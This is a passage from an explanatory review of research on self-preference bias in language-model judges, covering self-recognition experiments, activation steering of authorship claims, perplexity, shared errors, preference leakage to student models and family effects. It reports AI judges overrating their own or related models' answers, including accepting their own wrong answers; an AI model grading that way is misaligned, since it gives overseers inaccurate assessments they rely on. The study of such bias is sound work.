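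Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model could reach 90% accuracy by always answering no. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Accuracy can be misleading here, because a model with some ability to recognise its own text would lose points by answering yes too often. The F1 score is a better guide. Every model scored below 30%, and a model that always answered yes would score 18%.

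In a harder version, the models chose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families wrote only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, models often linked good writing to GPT and Claude and described both as top-tier systems, so here too they seem to judge quality before they attribute authorship.

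GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never identified a text as their own. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty would be a bad idea, and in another it ruled out GPT-5 as not yet released. Yes-or-no tests may therefore underestimate what these models can distinguish, as they would have for GPT-4 in 2024. But reluctance can't explain every failure, because GPT-4.1 always named itself and was still wrong about most texts.

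Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, report better results for six frontier models on an easier task. One model wrote a story, another changed part of it, and the first had to find the change. Accuracy was consistently above chance, though it varied a lot between pairs of models. But any careful reader might notice a passage that doesn't fit the rest, so a model could succeed without recognising its own style.

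### Length and the choice of rival

Much of the disagreement about self-recognition comes from which texts a model's own output is compared with. When GPT-4 saw BBC summaries one at a time, its relative confidence that it was the author was 71% against human-written summaries but 53% against GPT-3.5's. A model can tell its own text from human writing by knowing what chatbots sound like, so success at this is weak evidence that it could find its own answer among eight from other chatbots.

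In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether a small model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, could recognise its own text in four collections of 1,000 to 1,188 texts each. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery of the news-summary study.) At first, the model could tell its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in three. But its texts were often longer, and it was using length as a clue. After they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model mostly lost the ability to tell its own text from that of other chat models, though it could still tell it from human text.

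When shown one text at a time, the chat model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to the human one in 57% to 66% of cases in three collections, and did no better than chance in the fourth. The base version of the same model was at chance in all four. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a chat model learns its own style during the training after pretraining, when it is exposed to a lot of its own output. They also checked whether the model recognised its text because it was easy to predict. The model's own text was usually easier for it to predict, but this had little relation to its answers, and it would often have been more accurate if it had relied on that signal alone.

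### Looking inside the model

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for what the model uses to claim authorship. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had classified correctly and subtracted the average activations for human text from those for its own, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. When they added this direction at the right layer and strength while the model was answering, the model claimed to have written everything it read, including human text. Subtracting it made the model deny having written any of the texts. When they removed the direction from the activations altogether, the model's claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%.

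Adding the direction to a text as the model read it also made the model more likely to claim the text as its own. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like this direction when it answers questions about authorship. But the texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical, so the direction may mostly represent what a chatbot's reply sounds like. The experiments also don't show whether it affects which text the model prefers.

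*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) applied the same technique to preference, building a direction from a judge's biased and unbiased verdicts. Adding it shifted a self-preferring judge towards unbiased verdicts, whether or not the judge was told who had written the summaries. Because the direction was built from verdicts rather than from correct guesses about authorship, this doesn't show that recognition was involved.

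A model may also react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain chat models were about each next word as they read answers to 20 prompts. All five models in the main comparison were less uncertain when reading their own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of uncertainty) in models with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats roughly equals having a third fewer plausible next words. This could be a faint form of recognition, or the text could be easier for the model to follow.

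*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that a model may also recognise its own text by comparing it with activations left over from its earlier intention to write it. That could work within one conversation, but not for a judge that reads the answer in a new prompt.

### Names and labels in current judges

A judge might still recognise its own text by its style when the authors' names are hidden. If recognition causes the bias, showing the names should increase it by helping judges that were unsure. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, the bias shrank slightly when the names were shown. The judges also had instructions not to work out which model had written what.

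The tests by Bai and colleagues, though they used older models, make it unlikely that the names added nothing because the judges had already recognised their answers. A better defence of the recognition hypothesis is that a judge may not connect a name to itself, as when GPT-5 concluded that GPT-5 didn't exist. Yet most of the models that Bai and colleagues tested correctly identified their own family. The two GPT judges also had the largest biases in the medical test, although GPT-5 almost never identified a text as its own. Ansari and colleagues describe the bias as an affinity for the model's own output, which fits these results better than recognition does.

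Chae and colleagues showed, using lists of story ideas, that telling a judge a text is its own changes the score. Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six of the ten judges raised their marks for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 took 0.34 points off selections labelled as another model's but didn't raise its marks for those labelled as its own. Claude Opus 4.7 added 0.28 points to selections labelled as its own and scored the others about the same.

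The effect also occurred with longer texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised a proposal's overall mark by 0.20 compared with the "other model" label. It raised the marks for novelty and excitement by similar amounts but lowered the mark for feasibility by 0.12. The true author had no significant effect on the marks.

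Chae and colleagues see this as support for a broad version of the recognition hypothesis, in which a judge favours work it believes to be its own, whether it works that out or someone tells it. They think the judges showed no self-preference on the unlabelled lists because the lists gave them too little to recognise. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so the lists did contain a signature, but it is unknown whether the judges could have used it.

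The label experiments show how a judge behaves when it is told who wrote a text, but not whether it recognises its own text without a label. They are most relevant where a system marks text as the judge's own, such as when a model reviews its own draft in the same conversation. Even there the evidence is mixed, because models in the revision experiment described earlier showed no sign of defending their own drafts.

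## Why would a judge favour its own text without knowing whose it is?

A judge that can't tell its own text from another model's may still prefer its own. The same parameters produce both the answer and the verdict, so whatever led the model to a certain wording or conclusion when it wrote may also lead it to favour that wording or conclusion when it grades. Researchers have looked for the cause in how predictable the text is to the judge, in the style the model picked up during training, and in the mistakes and standards that generator and judge share.

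### Familiar wording

As a language model reads, it gives every possible next piece of text a probability. Suppose a judge reads the advice "Drink plenty of water" and, counting each word as one piece, gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.625. The likelihood of the phrase is the product of these numbers, 1/16. Long texts always have tiny likelihoods, so researchers use an average per piece, here the fourth root of 1/16, which is 0.5. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average. For a text of *n* pieces with probabilities *p*,

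perplexity = exp(−[sum of log *p*] / *n*)

The phrase has a perplexity of 2, meaning that the judge was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. If the judge gives the words of "Keep yourself well hydrated" probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This wording gives the same advice but is harder for the judge to predict.

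A model tends to write text that it finds probable, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. If judges rate low-perplexity text more highly, they will favour their own answers even when they don't recognise them.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers. They first measured self-preference in eight early judges. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. This 52-point difference was the largest of the eight, but it probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If they picked the worse answer by mistake just 5% of the time, more than a third of GPT-4's recorded losses would be errors, and GPT-4 would be right to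 disagree.

They then took six open models and grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose a given answer. Four of the six judges leaned towards the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the judge had written either answer. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may really be a preference for familiar text.

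The test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the researchers couldn't obtain their perplexities, so it doesn't cover the judge with the largest bias. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did, but they had written none of the answers in the collection, so those results can't show whether the reaction leads to self-preference.

### How much of the family effect does familiarity account for?

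Awuni and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their four families of open models, where no judge graded its own text. They recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log probability per piece was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, as in the example of the two phrases.

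Next, they added this measure to a regression that already accounted for answer quality, style and length. Before they added it, the coefficient for sharing a family was 0.299, meaning a judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 35% higher when the answer came from its own family. Adding the measure reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The remaining family effect was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

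The drop doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of the family preference. The Qwen models might, for example, have learned from their training data that a good answer is a numbered list with a short summary at the end. A Qwen judge would then find such answers easy to predict and would also rate them highly, but making an answer less predictable might not lower its rating at all. The regression would look the same whether predictability raised the ratings or training caused both the predictability and the high ratings. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the judge is right to reward.

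The 61% figure is also uncertain. In this kind of regression, adding a variable that helps predict the verdicts can rescale the other coefficients, so their values before and after the addition aren't strictly comparable. Awuni and colleagues treat the figure as a description of how the two measures move together.

Pombal and colleagues tried to hold familiarity fixed by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. For each of nine open judges, they sorted the outputs of all twelve generators into four equal groups, from most to least predictable. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the overestimation ratio within a group should be about 1. In the most predictable group, it was 1.48 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to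 give reliable figures.

Only the programming result clearly counts against the familiarity explanation. Even there, a band containing a quarter of all outputs is wide, and a judge's own programs may be the most predictable ones in it. Recognition looks like a more promising explanation on the same problems, where the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge said it had written and 0.72 for its other programs. But a judge may say it wrote whatever looks familiar.

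### Style and training data

Models differ in habits such as tone, layout and how they open an answer. If a judge favours its own habits, giving all the answers the same style should reduce its self-preference. Chen and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. They measured the change with the DBG score, which is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a reference panel gives them.

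The attractive style lowered the score for the base Llama 3.1 models from 18.7 to 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and from 3.3 to 1.4 at 70 billion. The humorous style lowered it for the Qwen2.5 chat models from 8.4 to 5.9 at 7 billion parameters and from 2.0 to 1.2 at 72 billion.

The researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the reference panel for this experiment because it had done the rewriting. This change can't explain the lower scores. When two models judge the same pairs of answers, any win the panel gives one model is a loss for the other, so the sum of their two DBG scores is the same with any panel. For the Llama pair, the sum fell from 22.0 to 8.6, which means the two judges' verdicts became more similar.

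It is less clear that style was the reason. If DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker model's answers more than the stronger model's, the two sets would have become closer in quality. A weak judge that often guesses would then make fewer errors in its own favour, and its DBG score would fall without any change in its preferences. Chen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the answers before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped. This suggests that the meaning changed little, but the comparison could miss small improvements in clarity.

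A different measure of style did not support this explanation. Awuni and colleagues calculated the overall similarity between the judge's and the generator's texts, and it didn't help predict the judge's support (p = 0.91). They point out that this kind of measure can miss surface habits such as lists and hedging, which are the most likely to matter here.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations with the same settings. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points. For comparison, they report scores of 10.5 and 2.1 in one place and 6.1 and 7.6 in another, and label both pairs as the developers' chat versions. The first pair probably belongs to the base models.

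The comparison with the chat versions is more useful, because base models are poor judges and almost any fine-tuning would improve them. It suggests that models disagree less when they have had the same later training. But shared training changes both how a model writes and what it rewards, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a shared style from that of shared standards. Some self-preference also remained, which Chen and colleagues think may come from pretraining.

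### What the attention scores add

Chen and colleagues also examined attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text affects what a language model computes next. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B judge each other's answers and averaged the attention each answer received in every layer.

Both judges gave more attention to the chat version's answers, which were generally better. But each judge also gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them. Answer quality can't explain this difference, because both judges read the same answers.

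The attention analysis is still weak evidence about the cause of self-preference. The researchers didn't change the attention to see whether the verdict changed with it. The judge might attend to a text because it is familiar, or because the judge has already begun to favour it. The analysis also covers only one pair of models, a base model and a chat version made by training it further.

### Making the same mistake twice

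Familiarity and style concern how an answer reads. A judge can also favour its own answer because it would have reached the same conclusion.

Suppose a shop raises a price of $100 by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The item now costs $96, because the cut applies to $120. A model that treats the two changes as cancelling out will answer $100. If a second copy of the model grades the answers by working through the problem, it will probably also get $100, so it will mark that answer correct and an outside model's $96 wrong. It can do this without any information about who wrote them, and it would have accepted $100 from a person too.

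Suppose a model gets ten problems wrong on a 100-problem test, and an equally good outside model gets ten different ones wrong. Both should score 90, but a judge that is a copy of the first model makes the same mistakes, so it gives that model 100. It gives the outside model 80, taking off ten points for real mistakes and ten for correct answers that differ from its own. If the outside model made five of the same mistakes as the judge, it would get 90 and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 10.

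*Verification Mirage* (2026) looked for this effect in six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from all six, in a fresh conversation and without being told who had written them. Even after the analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the models were and how easy their mistakes were to miss, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' wrong answers. For a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting 37% to 68% of its own.

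These results are consistent with shared error, but they don't rule out a preference for familiar wording. A model's wrong answers usually use the wording it can predict most easily, so either cause could raise the odds.

Unrelated models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between models that share a developer or underlying design, and between more accurate models. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern on criteria that every generator had failed, where the only correct verdict is a fail. Judges from five families agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they must have been passing some of the same failures.

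Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the overlap. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula for *n* votes with average correlation ρ gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

independent votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report.

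### Is a shared standard a bias?

Many questions have no correct answer, but models still apply standards to the answers. Wataoka and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explains that it can't see the user's surroundings and then gives a list, while GPT-3.5 just gives a list. Each model preferred its own answer. People preferred GPT-3.5's, so by the usual measures only GPT-4's choice counts towards self-preference bias.

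Wataoka and colleagues found that GPT-4's self-preference often involved differences in approach that weren't mistakes, such as whether to state assumptions before answering. They suggest that an advanced model learns policies for how to answer and, when two answers are about equally good, favours the one that follows those policies.

Judges seem to have different standards. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that four judges differed in how much they valued content that appeared in only one of the answers. Three had a length bias, but the fourth, Skywork, did not, which the paper suggests may be due to its training.

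Suppose a judge values completeness and gives one point for each relevant fact. Its own answers contain eight each and a rival's contain six, so it scores them 8 and 6. If it would give the rival 8 for an answer with eight relevant facts, it is applying the same taste to both. If it would give only 7, it is treating its own text differently.

A judge can produce a biased ranking even if it applies the same preferences to every answer. For example, its own answers may rank higher because they include eight facts. That ranking is right if readers need all eight, but the judge overrates its own answers if readers would prefer a shorter answer with the six most important facts.

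The fix depends on whether the judge's taste is consistent. If it is, instructions stating how much completeness is worth might change the judge's marks. Those instructions wouldn't help if the judge gave its own text an extra point for the same number of facts.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) came closest to testing these explanations against one another. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, each giving a choice and a short reason. The models then judged pairs of these answers in which exactly one choice was correct. Mahbub and Feng were most interested in the pairs where the judge's own choice was wrong.

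Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then picked their own wrong answers less often. In a later test with four more judges, Mistral Small's accuracy on pairs where its own answer was wrong rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality, and the change had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answers. Mahbub and Feng attribute the result to weaker self-recognition, but familiarity could also explain it, because a model's own text is unusually probable to that model and even a small change tends to make it noticeably less predictable.

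Mahbub and Feng next had the judge rewrite the rival's correct answer in its own words. If style or familiarity were the only cause, this should have removed the judge's preference for its own wrong answer. Instead, the preference grew. They conclude that when both answers sound alike, the judge picks the one it agrees with. Alternatively, a judge may rewrite an argument less convincingly when it disagrees with the conclusion.

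A final experiment swapped the reasons, pairing the rival's correct choice with the judge's reason and the judge's wrong choice with the rival's reason. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, which suggests that a familiar explanation can outweigh the judge's own conclusion. The two smaller judges became less likely to pick it. Both results could also occur if every judge preferred the better-argued reason, because the larger models probably write better ones.

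Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test of familiarity would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. The same approach could separate all the explanations. Researchers could start with questions that the judge got wrong, have another model prepare altered versions of the judge's answer, and compare each version with the same rival answer. The explanations make different predictions about the judge's preference for the altered answer:

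| Change to the judge's answer | Kept the same | If familiarity is the cause | If style is the cause | If shared error is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less predictable synonyms | Layout, tone and conclusion | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Different layout and tone | Perplexity and conclusion | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Correct conclusion instead of the judge's mistake | Perplexity, layout and tone | Little change | Little change | Falls |

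Outside judges and people would also have to rate every version to check that changing the wording and layout hadn't made the answer worse. To test for shared standards, the researchers could change the instructions instead of the answer. If a judge favours its long answers because it grades the task on completeness, telling it that readers want the shortest correct answer should reduce the preference.

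The main difficulty would be changing the style without changing the perplexity, because a new layout usually changes how predictable the text is. Researchers might need to generate many rewrites and keep the few whose perplexity matches the original's. They would also need the judge's probabilities for text it reads, which Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get for GPT-4. The experiment would therefore be easiest to run on open models, although some of the largest measured biases are in commercial ones.

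## Does the bias reach relatives of the judge and models trained on its output?

A judge can favour its own text because of familiar wording, shared habits or shared mistakes, but text from other models can have these too. Two models from one developer may have learned the same habits from the same data, and a model trained on the judge's answers may have copied its habits. If so, stopping a model from grading itself would remove only part of the bias.

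A judge can be related to the model it grades in three ways. They can be the same model, as when GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers. They can belong to the same family, like Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Or the graded model may have been trained on the judge's output. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was trained on output from OpenAI's models, so its answers may resemble a GPT judge's own, even though another group built it from a different base model. Outsiders can rarely detect this last kind of relationship because most developers don't disclose their training data.

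### Training students on the judge's answers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on their answers. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each model's answers, making six student models. They started from base models because chat versions might already have learned from other models' text.

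They then paired students built on the same base model, had both answer the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and asked the source models to pick the better answers. One pair consisted of a Mistral student of GPT-4o and a Mistral student of Gemini. The GPT-4o student had a win rate of 55.1% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that the two judges give that student:

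leakage score = ½ × [(W(*a*, A) − M(*a*)) / M(*a*) + (W(*b*, B) − M(*b*)) / M(*b*)]

W(*a*, A) is the win rate that judge A gives its student *a*, and M(*a*) is the average of the win rates that judges A and B give *a*. In the example, M is 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's. Each judge gives its own student a win rate 9.15 points above that student's average, so the score is ½ × (9.15 / 45.95 + 9.15 / 54.05) = 18.4%.

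When the judges can't declare ties, the formula reduces to *d* / [4M(1 − M)], where *d* is the gap between the win rates that the two judges give the same student. If the students are about equally good, M is close to one half and the score is almost the same as *d*. Here *d* is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points.

The score therefore measures how much two judges disagree in favour of their own students, and it can't be used to tell which judge is biased. Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to those human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

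A difference in judging skill could also produce a positive score. If Gemini's student is better and GPT-4o can't tell, GPT-4o's verdicts will be closer to an even split than Gemini's. But guessing can't push the weaker student's win rate above 50%, and GPT-4o picked its own student more than half the time, so poor judging alone doesn't explain the example.

These are the scores for each pair of judges, averaged over the two benchmarks:

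| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage was common but not universal. GPT-4o and Llama gave nearly the same verdicts on each other's students, which could mean that neither was biased or that they had similar preferences. GPT-4o and Gemini also showed leakage in Chinese, with an average score of 32.1%. The size of the effect is less certain, since rewording the judges' instructions raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

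Smaller students tended to produce somewhat higher scores. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the score averaged 26.8% for a Llama student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur in every answer, such as the format.

### How far the leakage travels

The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the source of the training data. To save money, they used only Mistral students, with data originally from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

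| Source of the student's training data, relative to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative (GPT-4o for the judge GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash for Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative (GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash for Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

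The second and third rows show that the leakage is almost as strong after an extra generation. A Mistral model learned from GPT-4o, a new Mistral model learned from the first one, and GPT-4o still favoured the new one. A developer's model could therefore pick up a judge's habits from an open model, even if the developer never used the judge's output directly.

Leakage was much weaker between different models in the same family, and it nearly disappeared with older relatives. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in design and training data. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also weaker judges, and a judge that often guesses will have a smaller gap with any other judge. Some of the drop may therefore come from poor judging rather than a more distant relationship.

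Students rarely learn from one source alone, so the researchers also trained them on mixed data. Each set had 30,000 examples, with 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the judge and the rest from human writing or a mixture of other models. The leakage score rose with the judge's share, and there was no clear threshold below which it vanished.

The leakage score depended heavily on how the student learned from the judge. The scores so far come from students trained to reproduce the judge's answers. Li and colleagues also trained students with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one labelled better. These students learned first from human-written examples, then from the judge's choices between two answers to each prompt. Their leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that copied the judge's answers. When the researchers instead put four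 of the judge's answers in a model's prompt, without any training, the score was −2.7%.

### What the students pick up

The judges didn't seem able to identify their students' answers. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when asked whether a student of theirs had written an answer, and 30% to 52% of the time when choosing between two answers. A small text classifier identified which of the three sources a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. So the students' answers contained clear traces of their source, and the judges favoured those traces without being able to identify them. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge can prefer familiar text without recognising the author.

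To find out what the signature consists of, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' answers to neutralise the style, the formatting or the wording. With GPT and Gemini as judges, neutralising the style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, compared with 9.8% for the formatting and 11.2% for the wording. With Llama and Gemini, neutralising the style or the formatting cut the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but neutralising the wording hardly changed it. Part of the drop may have occurred because answers rewritten by one model become more alike, which gives the judges less to disagree about.

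The leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming. A judge's preferences probably matter less when it can check the answer.

Evidence from real leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0, with a GPT-4 judge, ranked the three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, a leaderboard based on people's votes. It ranked the GPT-4 judge itself one place higher. With about 40 models in the comparison, shifts that small could easily be due to chance.

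### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

A shared developer or shared training data is only a rough sign that two models behave alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the likeness directly by comparing the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone:

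similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models that put average probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the correct option, and questions with *k* options,

expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The expected agreement between two models is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3 = 0.41. If they choose the same option on 70% of questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. A similarity of 0 means they agree only as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

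The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that were more similar to it, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84.

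Much of that correlation reflects quality, because good models tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The effect was generally larger for small judges. In one example of the bias, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, where the answers could be checked, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

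This is probably the shared-mistake problem again. The result extends beyond family preference because the similar models can come from different developers. A leaderboard that leaves out the judge's own family would still favour any other model that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation, which doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, they would need to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable. Their control for accuracy is also imperfect, because it uses the multiple-choice answers while the judges saw free text. If a model that resembles the judge gives better explanations than its multiple-choice score suggests, some of the marks it earns for quality will be attributed to similarity.

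They also asked whether models are becoming more alike. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among chat-style models than base models. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, discussed earlier, found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes. If the link still holds for newer models, judges from other companies are becoming less independent as they improve.

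### Same-family estimates from 2026

Awuni and colleagues and Spiliopoulou and colleagues kept family preference apart from self-preference, but they only tested models from 2024 and earlier.

There is also a same-family estimate for newer commercial models, but it may not measure family preference. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to 500 requests that could put a child at risk, using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Its regression on 7,489 individual verdicts had terms for each judge's strictness, how often each model gives unacceptable responses, and whether judge and model belong to the same family. The family coefficient was −0.350 on the log-odds of an "unacceptable" verdict, so a judge's odds of rejecting a response were about 30% lower when the response came from its own family. A response with a 50% chance of rejection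 from an unrelated judge would have a 41% chance from a related one.

The regression lists five models, and the number of verdicts almost exactly matches five models, 500 prompts and three judges. Three of the five models are the judges, and the other two are Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2. So each judge's only "family member" appears to be itself, and the coefficient measures self-preference. The benchmark also scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which are relatives of two judges. Including them, with a separate term for relatives, would have given an estimate of preference for relatives. The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues can't separate family preference from self-preference either.

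The effect didn't change the benchmark's conclusions. The gaps between models were large, and GPT-5.4 still had a high failure rate and Opus 4.6 a fairly low one when the researchers weighted the judges differently or left out Opus as a judge. Checking the results without Opus was necessary because its judgments normally make up 70% of the score.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that can read images, many of them related, write captions for 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores. The researchers rescaled every judge's average scores to the same mean and spread to remove differences in strictness, then did the same across judges for each caption writer to remove differences in quality. The adjusted scores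 show whether a judge rated a given writer higher or lower than the other judges did.

All twelve models rated their own captions above that baseline, both with and without references. To look for preferences between models, Koyama and colleagues examined four that use a version of Alibaba's Qwen as their language component, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo 7B. Different developers built these models on the same foundation, so they are not one family in the usual sense. When the four graded one another, the judge favoured the other model in 9 of the 12 pairs.

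If every pair were a coin toss, nine or more positive results would occur about 7% of the time. A better test compares the Qwen group with the other possible groups of four from the twelve models. Among all 495 groups, it had the second-largest number of positive pairs, so a shared foundation probably does matter. However, the number of positive pairs doesn't show how large the preference is.

The LLaVA models are a possible example of inherited bias outside a controlled experiment. LLaVA-1.5 rated two of its successors 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above the baseline. One reused a component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and the other was trained partly on image descriptions written by a model in the same line. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other strongly, although different companies made them. Koyama and colleagues say they can't determine why without knowing what data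 proprietary models were trained on.

The rescaling makes individual figures sensitive to outliers. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B such a low score that it stretched the scale for every other judge of that model. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preference for itself nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.93.

### When a model revises on its own advice

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, then repeatedly criticises and revises it, so any bias in its verdicts can affect the text itself.

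Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-preference bias in six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini. In one task, each model translated text from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. It marked its own translation from 0 (perfect) down to −25, deducting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. It then revised the translation, keeping a revision only if its own mark went up. The researchers defined bias as the model's mark minus the true mark, averaged over the examples.

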